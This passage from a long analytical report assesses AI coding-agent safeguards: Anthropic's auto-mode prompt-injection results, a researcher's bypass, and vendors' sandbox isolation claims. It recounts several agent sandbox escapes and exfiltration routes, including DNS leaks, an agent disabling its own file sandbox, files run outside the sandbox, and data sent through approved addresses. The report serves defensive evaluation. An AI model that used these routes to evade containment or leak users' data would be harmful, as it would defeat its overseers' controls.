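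Auto mode may have contributed little to the lack of successful attacks. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that is an average over the same three models, it corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in auto mode. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the runs without permission checks. Anthropic wrote that the results should be read as a measurement of the underlying model. The benefit of such a check is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review.

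The same announcement also reported a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research company replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Still, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people tire of approving them.

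Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of those attacks to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% covers both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't.

| Published | Test | Auto mode failed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
| March | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
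| April | 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| August | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| August | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| August | 720 prompt injection attempts per model | 0% |

The first five rates measure how often auto mode allowed dangerous actions, while the last measures how often an attack both fooled the agent's model and got past auto mode. The newest models resisted nearly all of Trajectory Labs' attacks on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. A product can therefore miss 7% or 11% of dangerous actions in some tests and still have no successful attacks in another.

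### What the zero rules out

By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the attack success rate is about 4% if the 72 scenarios are the independent units, and about 0.4% if all 720 runs are. Someone who tried 20 different attacks of this kind would have a better than even chance of at least one success at the 4% rate, and about an 8% chance at the 0.4% rate.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol could help show which limit is more accurate. If its 42 successes came from about 40 different scenarios, the repeats added real information. If they came from five scenarios that worked almost every time, the limit should be near 4%. Anthropic's announcement didn't include a breakdown by scenario, but a buyer could ask for one.

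Neither limit applies to a new kind of attack, because the 72 scenarios don't test it. Even if such an attack worked 90% of the time, finding no successful attacks in those scenarios would be just as likely.

The attacks were new to Anthropic, which rules out the simplest form of contamination, but they had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Attackers who could work directly against Opus 5 in auto mode might do better, as NIST's testers did against the model they targeted.

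### A counter-example and Anthropic's reply

According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 26 August that he got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code. He reported success in three of five runs in each of two configurations and in four of five runs in a third.

These results measure how reliably one attack works after Rehberger had designed it to succeed, so they can't show what share of all attacks would. For the configuration that worked four times out of five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%. More runs would narrow that interval but still wouldn't give a general success rate. In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger describes the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". They do show that at least one attack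 can work repeatedly, which refutes any claim that none can.

Whether the finding contradicts the Trajectory Labs result depends on what counts as prompt injection. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison at first treated the attack as prompt injection. A reader then pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, and Willison (2026) agreed. The attack is therefore not prompt injection under the usual definition and belongs to a different category from the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict the finding of zero successful attacks in those scenarios.

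It is still a bypass of auto mode, because in March Anthropic had listed running code that the agent has no basis to trust among the things auto mode blocks by default. The distinction also matters little to a user whose computer has just run a stranger's program.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, reported by The Next Web, the company called it a "convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and "not a security guarantee". Rehberger advises running coding agents in a sandbox and restricting their network access.

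### Which statements were overclaims

Anthropic's written caveats were mostly good. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backward for someone who already checks every action carefully. In August, it wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommended that people review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice comes near the end of an article listed as a 16-minute read.

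Two members of the Claude Code team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, made bolder claims. When Willison interviewed them at a conference in early July, Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). After the August announcement, Shihipar wrote on Twitter that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out.

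Wu's remark was an overclaim even before Rehberger's report. The evidence Anthropic published a month later included a 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks, which is too high for the qualifier "pretty much" to cover. Wu then made the narrower claim that, for the main categories of risk, auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer. The study with 1,053 testers supports this claim for dangerous commands, but it didn't test whether people notice prompt injections.

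Shihipar's remark was an overclaim, though it may have been half a joke. An agent in auto mode still has all three parts of the trifecta, and a test of 72 scenarios can't show that nobody will exploit them. The day after the announcement, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but asked for more independent confirmation. He also described a kind of attack that no version of auto mode seemed likely to stop.

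The August article is harder to judge because it mixes careful and careless sentences. "On every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review" is a fair summary of the published results because it covers only Anthropic's own tests. The claim in a chart caption that auto mode "protects against prompt injections both in tool calling and browser GUI use" is an overclaim. The caption gives no rate, and the test behind it could hardly distinguish auto mode's effect from the models' own resistance.

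Anthropic also wrote that no attack in the evaluation had succeeded against "any of our models". The reported results cover three models and exclude Opus 4.7, the model used to optimize the attacks. At least some of the attacks presumably succeeded against it.

Anthropic answered Rehberger's bypass with "not a security guarantee," which wasn't an overclaim and is consistent with the written caveats. But it should show users those words when auto mode first starts, especially now that the mode starts by default.

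Some press coverage also overclaimed, by exaggerating the risk. The Next Web concluded that a model with tools "will follow what it reads" when someone else wrote the text. In Trajectory Labs' test, the newest Claude models almost never followed such text, and Rehberger's attack didn't depend on the model doing so.

### A headline that stays true

Anthropic's headline claim was that, with auto mode on, no attack in an independent evaluation succeeded against any of its models. A version that survives both the missing model and Rehberger's finding could read:

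> In a July 2026 test, none of 72 prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude Code 2.1.205 in auto mode, in ten runs each with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. We paid Trajectory Labs to run the test, using attacks optimized against an older model. Only about 0.1% succeeded without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models. The test did not cover other kinds of attack. In August, a researcher got Opus 5 in auto mode to run hostile code in 10 of 15 runs. Auto mode is a best-effort check and not a security guarantee, so we recommend a sandbox for work that may attract attackers.

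The first sentence would work as a headline by itself. It would stay true even if a later attack succeeded, because it describes one test of one version.

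## Checking what an agent sandbox keeps apart

Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one", so a buyer still has to judge the sandbox. Vendors describe their sandboxes as isolated, secure or sealed, but a buyer can't tell from these words what the agent is kept from reaching.

### Reading a claim of "isolation"

An isolation claim is checkable if it states what the agent can't reach, what stops it, in which mode this holds, and who can change the mode. "The agent runs in an isolated environment" states none of these. This invented example states all four: "In 'deny all' mode, a firewall outside the sandbox refuses every outgoing connection, and only an administrator can change the mode."

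Reviewers can easily overlook whether an agent can switch off its own sandbox. In DeepSeek Harness, software for running AI agents, an agent could switch off the file sandbox without anyone's approval. Text from an attacker could push it to do so, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026). Until newer versions fixed the flaw, the sandbox wasn't a boundary, because the restriction depended on what the model decided.

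A sandbox can keep an agent apart from at least six things, and each separation needs its own mechanism.

| Kept apart from the agent | What enforces the separation | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Operating system rules, or the choice of folders to share with a virtual machine | Which folders can the agent read, and which can it change? |
| Other processes (running programs) | The operating system or a virtual machine | Which programs and background services can the agent contact? |
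| The kernel | A virtual machine or a substitute kernel | Does the agent's code share a kernel with the user's computer or with other customers? |
| Outgoing network traffic | A firewall or proxy outside the sandbox | What can the agent reach by default, and which traffic does the filter not cover? |
| Credentials | A proxy outside the sandbox that adds keys to approved requests | Does any key enter the sandbox, and what can the agent do without seeing it? |
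| Outside programs that later read the agent's output | Often nothing; sometimes an approval step, or the same restrictions for those programs | Which programs outside the sandbox load or run files that the agent wrote? |

Two products that "isolate files" can differ in what they let an agent read and change. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project but write only inside it, and it blocks the network by default so that commands can't send out what they read. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that contains only the folders shared with it. Customers can make a shared folder read-only, readable and writable, or writable without deletion. Buyers worried about leaks mainly need to know what the agent can read, while those worried about damage need to know what it can change.

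A sandbox can also keep a key secret while letting the agent use it. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, has a firewall outside the sandbox that adds the key to requests for a chosen service. Code inside the sandbox never receives the key, but it can make any request that the key and the firewall's rules permit. In the Vercel article *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) therefore recommends limiting each key to the operations the job requires.

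Mechanisms for protecting keys have bugs too. In Docker Sandboxes, an update to a third-party agent kit could send a developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker, even though the developer had approved only an earlier version of the kit. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* lists version 0.55.0 as the first fixed version, and The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) covered the flaw in December.

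### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Vendors often name a technology, such as "container" or "virtual machine", instead of stating what it separates. These technologies differ mainly in which kernel the agent's code uses.

| Technology | Kernel | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's own | Claude Code on a developer's machine | The user has to judge requests for exceptions |
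| Hardened container | A substitute that handles most requests itself | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service | No access to the user's own files |
| Virtual machine | A complete kernel of its own | Claude Cowork, Vercel Sandbox | Slower start; harder to monitor from outside |

An operating-system sandbox restricts what an ordinary program can do, but the program still uses the computer's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let it out. A plain container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes, has the same weakness. Claude.ai uses gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the code and the real one. A virtual machine goes further by running its own kernel, which is separated from the host computer by a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has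 to break the hypervisor.

Hypervisors do have flaws. On 3 October 2026, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed that the researcher Paulos Yibelo had found a previously unknown one in KVM, the part of Linux that runs Vercel's virtual machines. Yibelo reported gaining full control of the host from inside a virtual machine. Two days later, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Vercel had not yet said which versions were affected, so other companies that use KVM couldn't tell whether they were exposed.

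A virtual machine is still generally the strongest of the three, but only for files, processes and the kernel. It doesn't restrict the network unless someone adds a filter. Tuttle explains why outgoing traffic, or egress, matters: "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." A buyer who hears "every agent runs in its own virtual machine" has learned about the kernel but still needs answers about the network, credentials and outside programs.

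The strongest sandbox technology isn't always the most suitable. When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product became unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent outside it and now runs only the agent's commands inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic chooses a technology partly based on who will supervise the agent. Developers can usually judge whether a shell command is safe, but most office workers can't. Asking office workers to approve exceptions would provide no protection, so Cowork's boundary is always on.

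### Vendors' wording beside their specifications

Vercel has made three claims of different strength about the same firewall. Its announcement of the firewall's domain filtering said that compromised code "cannot exfiltrate data". Its documentation page, *Sandbox firewall*, says that untrusted code can touch user data "without a risk of it getting exfiltrated". *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* says that the same policies "reduce data exfiltration risk". Only the third claim is safe to make. Oddly, the documentation uses its most modest wording for the strictest setting, "deny-all", which blocks all outgoing traffic and which Vercel calls useful "to reduce the chance of data exfiltration".

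Vercel's documentation has improved. In the version of 10 February 2026, Vercel told customers that rules based on domain names maintain "fine-grain access control" even where many services share the same infrastructure. By 16 September, Vercel had added a warning that such a rule controls which domain name a connection uses, but not which application behind that name receives the request. It also suggested narrower rules and showed how to enforce them. These additions are honest scoping, but the promise of no risk stayed near the top of the page.

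AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells the AgentCore Code Interpreter, where agents run code they have written. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* warns that running arbitrary code can compromise data and presents "secure code execution" as a way to avoid this. AWS's *Resource management* is more specific and lists three network modes, including one called Sandbox.

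| Product | Broad wording | What the vendor specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel Sandbox | Compromised code "cannot exfiltrate data" | Unrestricted internet access by default; domain rules don't control which application behind a name gets the request |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter, Sandbox mode | "Complete isolation with no external access" (original wording) | "Limited external network access to AWS services" |
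| Docker Sandboxes, Balanced setting | "Default deny" | Allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services; doesn't inspect content |
| Claude Cowork | "Sealed VM" | The agent and its local tool servers run outside the virtual machine; connectors extend its reach |

Docker's "default deny" claim is accurate, because the Balanced setting refuses any destination that isn't on a list. But Docker fills that list in advance with whole categories of services, including code hosts. Its own documentation cautions that agents could use content on a broad allowed domain, such as github.com, to carry data out. Docker also tells customers, "You're responsible for understanding what your policies permit." Customers who accept the Balanced setting are therefore responsible for understanding a list that Docker wrote.

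E2B, another company that rents out sandboxes, is open about the gaps in its filter. It says its rules for domain names apply only to ordinary web traffic on the two standard ports. In *Internet access*, E2B also discloses that the default settings leave a gap through a public server for DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com. It recommends that customers run their own DNS server instead. A buyer who reads only "allow traffic to specific domains" would assume that all other traffic is blocked.

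### When data left through the network

The source for AWS's original claim about Sandbox mode is BeyondTrust (2026), which sells access-management software. Its researchers reported to AWS on 1 September 2025 that the mode still allowed DNS lookups, which could let data out of the sandbox. AWS reproduced the finding and rated its severity at 7.5 out of 10. It released a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it. On 23 December it told the researchers that it would change the description of the mode instead, and a week later it sent the finder a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

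Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* confirms that AWS treated the behavior as intended and updated its documentation instead of patching it. It also reports that the product kept showing network access as disabled while data was leaving, so a status message isn't evidence that a boundary holds.

BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route after all within about a month, so the problem was evidently fixable. The new documentation was more accurate than the old, and a vendor is entitled to decide that a product should do less than first claimed. But a company that had chosen Sandbox mode for its "complete isolation" needed to be told that the claim had changed.

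AWS also moved its strong claim of isolation to VPC mode, which connects the sandbox to a customer's private network. It told BeyondTrust that this mode "provides complete network isolation" and also gives access to private databases and internal services. AWS may have meant isolation from the public internet, but a sandbox that can query the customer's database is not completely isolated.

Vercel's case shows how much can depend on one verb. In August 2026, Tuttle wrote that code inside a Vercel sandbox "cannot modify or disable" the firewall, because the firewall runs outside the virtual machine. A caption in the same article makes a broader claim, that code "cannot modify or bypass the boundary". Two months later, the security startup AIR reported a flaw through which an agent could get data to an unauthorized server by way of an approved one. The agent didn't modify or disable the firewall,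 so the first sentence survived AIR's finding and the caption didn't. (Yibelo's flaw threatens the first sentence too, since code that controls the host could presumably turn off a firewall that runs there.)

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley, so this account comes only from AIR, which found the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

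Vercel could not easily dismiss such a finding, because it had already defined what counted as a break. In August, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million over two weeks for breaking its sandbox. The security boundary was the virtual machine, so escaping only the container inside it earned nothing. Vercel assumed that hostile code already had full control inside the virtual machine. On the network side, getting data out or reaching a destination the customer hadn't authorized counted as a break. These rules are more exact than anything in Vercel's marketing, and a buyer could copy them into a list of requirements. The offer also produced evidence, since Yibelo's flaw was reported through it.

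### When other programs trust the agent's files

Some sandboxes failed although the agent did only what it had permission to do. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported seven findings on four coding agents. Such agents are usually allowed to change files only inside the project. But programs outside the sandbox, such as the developer's code editor and its extensions, read project files and sometimes run what they find there. If an agent can write a file that one of these programs will later run, the agent can affect the whole computer.

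| Product | Outcome | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, three findings | Programs outside the sandbox ran code that the agent had put in project files | Fixed all three |
| Codex | A command that Codex treated as safe could run harmful code | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Agents could use a privileged background service outside the sandbox | Fixed |
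| Google Antigravity, two findings | Code ran outside the sandbox, in one case despite "Secure Mode" | Accepted as valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit |

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors this handover from agents to other programs, so they gain if buyers distrust built-in sandboxes. But their findings have outside support, since vendors fixed five of the seven vulnerabilities and Google accepted the other two as valid.

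Google did not patch the Antigravity findings, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, on the grounds that the developer must first fall for a trick or trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar replies that developers trust other people's projects every day. Google may be right that the flaws are a low priority, but the difficulty of an attack affects how often it will succeed, not whether it is possible. A vendor can cite that difficulty to defend a claim that its product reduces risk, but not a claim that the agent cannot reach the rest of the computer, because one working route makes that claim false.

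The Codex finding involved a command filter used in place of a boundary. Codex let listed commands run without approval because they seemed only to read information. It checked each command's name, but a command's options and the project's settings can change what it does. A boundary doesn't have to predict what a command will do. A filter can still spare users needless approval requests, but a vendor that counts it as part of the sandbox should explain what limits a command that the filter wrongly approves.

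Cohen and colleagues also found that a real operating-system sandbox can have the same weakness as a filter. Antigravity's macOS sandbox rules allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. Rules that allow only a list of permitted operations fail more safely, because an operation nobody thought of stays blocked. A vendor can easily say which kind of rules it uses.

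### Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes

Willison (2026) often complains that vendors rarely document sandboxes thoroughly, and that without details "it's hard to know how much I can trust them". Willison made an exception for Anthropic's May 2026 article on containing Claude, calling it a "fantastic overview". The article is one of the better disclosures by any vendor in this market, and both its contents and its omissions are useful.

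Anthropic specifies a mechanism for each of its three products. For claude.ai, it names gVisor and says that code runs on Anthropic's servers in a file system that lasts for one session. For Claude Code, it names the operating-system tools on macOS and Linux, and it has published the sandbox's source code so outsiders can audit it. For Cowork, it names the hypervisors, lists what the virtual machine can see, and says that the user's stored credentials stay outside it. A buyer could fill in most of the six rows for each product from this article alone.

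Anthropic also reports four risks it missed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported flaws in Claude Code, three of which let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust it. Claude Code now loads a project's settings only after the user agrees. Another missed risk was the monitoring gap in Cowork. Anthropic admits that its remedy, logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, is not the same as live monitoring.

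In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a request that looked harmless but included sending out stored credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Like Rehberger's figures, this measures the reliability of a single attack. It also shows a limit of guardrails that scan for injected instructions, because this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

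In the fourth failure, data left Cowork through an approved address. The sandbox has to allow connections to Anthropic's service because the agent can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic wrote that the "sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It then added a check that accepts only requests belonging to the user's own session.

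Anthropic learned from these cases that established components, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up, while parts it had written itself failed. Yibelo's later finding shows that established components can fail too, but it is still sensible for buyers to ask a vendor which parts of its sandbox are its own and who has tested them.

The omissions matter most to a customer who has to act. Anthropic doesn't state which versions contain the fixes, how long each flaw was open, or whether anyone lost data. It reports no outside test of the virtual machine or the network filter, although it reports results from outside tests of its models.

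Anthropic's reasoning about Cowork also has a gap. Anthropic praises the original design because nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. It then says that moving the agent outside had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the commands. That may be right, but Anthropic doesn't explain whether anything outside can now grant exceptions. Its comparison table also lists reliance on the user as not applicable for Cowork, even though users choose which folders to share and which connectors to add.

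### Exact claims and permitted routes

A vendor can make an exact claim about a sandbox by naming one separation and what enforces it. Examples are "In deny-all mode, code in the sandbox cannot open an outgoing connection", "the stored key never enters the virtual machine", and "commands can write only to this folder". Flaws may make any of these claims false, as Yibelo's flaw did for a boundary that many engineers trusted. But the vendor and the buyer would agree on what counts as a failure, and the vendor could make the claim true again by fixing the flaw.

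The claim that an agent "cannot exfiltrate data" is inexact because it describes an outcome rather than a boundary. To make it true, a vendor would have to close every route by which data could leave the sandbox, including the ones the agent needs for its work.

Suppose the purchasing agent from the first section runs in a virtual machine that can connect only to the company's mail server. The vendor's claim that the agent can reach no other server may be true, but the agent can still email the price list to a competitor, because the firewall checks where the connection goes and not whether the message should be sent. Neither a stronger virtual machine nor a better firewall of the same kind would prevent this. The company would have to restrict the agent's email, for instance by letting it write only to known suppliers. Even then, the agent could send one supplier another supplier's prices.

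Anthropic came to see its list of approved addresses as a list of abilities given to the agent, since allowing an address allows everything that can be done there. A buyer can apply this by writing down the worst thing a hijacked agent could do at each approved address. It might publish the company's source code on a code host, or it could empty the company's account through a payment service that limits neither amounts nor recipients.

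Most useful agents need at least one such route. Docker's strictest setting, Locked Down, blocks all outgoing traffic, including traffic to AI providers. Docker could accurately claim that "nothing leaves" under this setting, but a Claude agent inside the sandbox can't work until the customer allows a connection to Claude. Docker's example of a blocked provider address is api.anthropic.com, the same address through which data left Cowork.

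## Why vendors overclaim and buyers accept it

Vercel's rules for its million-dollar challenge show that a vendor can describe a product's limits in exact terms when it has a reason to. Many product pages are far vaguer and bolder. Carelessness explains some of this, but vendors also profit from overclaiming, and buyers have reasons to accept it.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is a standard economic account of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Its example is used cars. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons.

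Suppose two vendors sell guardrails to companies that each expect to lose $200,000 a year to attacks on their agents. Vendor A pays skilled attackers to test every version, and Vendor B doesn't. The invented figures below are per customer per year.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the guardrail prevents | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of supplying it | $110,000 | $20,000 |
| Net benefit, shared between vendor and customer | $50,000 | $20,000 |
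| Vendor's profit at a price of $100,000 | –$10,000 | $80,000 |

Both vendors advertise 99% detection. Buyers know that one product is much worse but not which one, so they expect an average benefit of $100,000 and won't pay more than that. Vendor A loses money at this price. It either leaves the market or cuts its testing until its guardrail is no better than B's. Once buyers realize that only weak guardrails are left, they will pay at most $40,000. B can still make a profit, but each sale now produces a net benefit of $20,000 instead of the $50,000 that A's product would have produced. Akerlof counts this loss of honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what buyers lose by being cheated.

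Nobody in this example believes the 99% claim. Buyers discount it equally for both vendors, but a vendor that drops the claim while its rival keeps it may look weaker. Overclaiming can therefore persist even when buyers are skeptical.

With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's version, a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 2. At a price *p* in that range, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer. Nobody will pay *p* for a car worth 0.75*p* on average, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

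Applied to guardrails, the argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Buyers can't judge quality before they buy. This is well supported. The two vendor-run comparisons described earlier disagreed widely about Amazon's guardrail, and few buyers could work out which result applied to them.
2. Vendors can judge the quality of their own products. This is doubtful, for reasons given below.
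3. Better guardrails cost more to supply. This is plausible. In the tests on contracts, a large general-purpose model did far better than the small detectors, and large models cost more to run.
4. Buyers won't pay extra for better guardrails. This is the least certain step. Someone could check it by comparing prices with results from one adaptive test of many products.

Akerlof's model also predicts that the market will shrink, but Mindgard counts hundreds of guardrails and gateways on sale and reports rapidly growing demand. Companies are adopting agents so quickly that demand might grow even in a market for lemons. Buyers may also be paying for something other than detection.

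### The market for silver bullets

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects the second step. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it will prevent burglaries. A hired burglar might be incompetent or unlike the real ones, and a real burglar looks for the gaps that the test missed. The alarm's manufacturer has the same problem, because it doesn't know what the next burglar will do either. Grigg sorts markets by who can judge the product:

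| | Buyer can judge | Buyer can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller can judge** | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller can't judge** | Insurance, where customers know their own risks best | Silver bullets (security) |

Grigg uses "silver bullet" to mean a product that sellers present as effective without any rational means of backing up the claim. Since neither sellers nor buyers can judge the product, buyers choose on other grounds, and Grigg thinks they mainly want to avoid blame. After a break-in, bad publicity can cost a company more than the break-in. Its competitors, worried about their own reputations, point to a protection that they have and the victim lacked. If three companies each own a different security product, each can reduce the risk of being blamed by buying the other two. All three end up with the same products, which the industry then calls "best practices".

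After that, a company that replaces one of the three with something better takes a risk, because if an attack still succeeds, the company has to explain why it did something unusual. Weak products can therefore stay on the list for years.

When Grigg invited comments on the essay in a blog post signed iang (2006), a reader objected that herding could produce more than one herd, and that banks and software companies might well settle on different lists. Grigg also presented the argument as a set of hypotheses, based on anecdotes rather than data.

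*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) reports on a later survey, which Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Buyers apparently learn little about a product even after using it for years. That fits both models, because it doesn't show what the sellers knew.

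### Which model fits guardrails

The lemons model applies to vendors' published numbers because a vendor knows which attacks it tested, which threshold it used and whether it trained on similar examples, and the buyer usually doesn't.

The silver-bullets model fits better when the question is how much protection a customer will get against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke defenses that had done very well in their developers' own tests. The developers had run the usual tests and believed the results, and nothing suggests that they were lying.

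But guardrails are easier to test than burglar alarms. Hundreds of people attacked agents in NIST's competition, and a vendor can hire a smaller team to attack its own product. A vendor that has never done this is partly ignorant by choice. The lemons model explains the choice, because the test costs money and buyers may not pay more for a product that has passed it. Both models therefore apply to such a vendor, which doesn't know how good its guardrails are because finding out may not be profitable.

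The models imply different remedies. If vendors already have the information, they need a reason to disclose it, but if nobody has it, someone must first pay for the tests.

Grigg suggests asking security vendors what they would most like to take from their competitors. If they want threat data, that counts against the silver-bullets model, because the data probably helps them make better products. If they want customer lists, that supports the model. Recent spending by large security companies helps answer a similar question.

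### What the acquirers paid for

Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight large vendors that had spent more than $2.0 billion in 18 months on start-ups that secure AI. For the 2025 deals, the table uses Forrester's prices and the dates in Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*. For the 2026 deals, the Promptfoo entry comes from Infosecurity Magazine (2026), and the other two come from Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* and *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (both 2026).

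| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| 29 May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million |
| 5 August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million |
| 3 September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
| 11 September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| 16 September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million |
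| 16 September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | – |
| 3 November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million together (reported) |
| 3 December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million |

Some of these prices are uncertain. The *M&A Annual Review 2025* from Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised Palo Alto Networks, puts the Protect AI deal at $700 million. Smaller deals continued in 2026. F5 bought SurePath AI in June, according to TechIntelPro's *F5 Launches AI Security Platform to Control Enterprise AI Risk* (2026). The software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

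Forrester's account of the buyers' motives mostly fits the silver-bullets explanation. The buyers wanted new products, experts and signs of early success with big customers, but "most importantly" they didn't want to be the only major vendor "without an AI security story". This is the herding Grigg describes, here among sellers. The 2026 deals are more mixed, because CrowdStrike and F5 evidently expect to learn something from theirs. CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode's data on vulnerabilities in its own product, and F5 is particularly interested in the models that Zenity uses to catch malicious activity.

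The prospect of a sale makes a bold claim now worth more to a start-up than a careful one later. CalypsoAI sold for more than four times the money it had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). Zenity (2026) announced on 3 August that it had raised $125 million, and four months later F5 agreed to pay $200 million more than the company's last valuation. If the August round set that valuation, its investors gained about 40% on paper in four months. A bad result on an adaptive test could reduce such a price, but if a customer discovered the weakness a year later, the new owner would have to deal with it. Mindgard calls reporting stellar figures a rational strategy for vendors in this market. That is an inference from the incentives, and only the records of the deals could show whether any acquirer paid extra for a detection rate.

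Acquirers then have to justify the purchase to shareholders and customers. Check Point put Lakera's 98% figure in the announcement of its deal. Palo Alto Networks (2025) promised "comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle" in the headline announcing that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI. Protect AI's second open detector later did badly in the tests on tool responses and contracts. A high price is no evidence that a company's detectors work. These results don't prove that Palo Alto overpaid, though, because it bought a whole company and not just one free classifier, and the tests came out a year later.

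### Buyers who need to show a control

Most companies that buy a guardrail have to satisfy someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer, a large customer or their own board. A procurement form might include the question "Does the product block prompt injection?" with only "yes" and "no" as answers. A vendor will tick "yes" whether its product blocks some prompt injection or hardly any. A buyer could also pass an audit with a guardrail that only logs violations, if the auditor checks only whether a guardrail is installed.

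Labels are a poor guide to what a product does. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes a "firewall" that evaluates the plugins and tool servers an agent uses. Akamai's Firewall for AI inspects prompts and responses. Both could satisfy a checklist that asks for an AI firewall, although they cover different risks.

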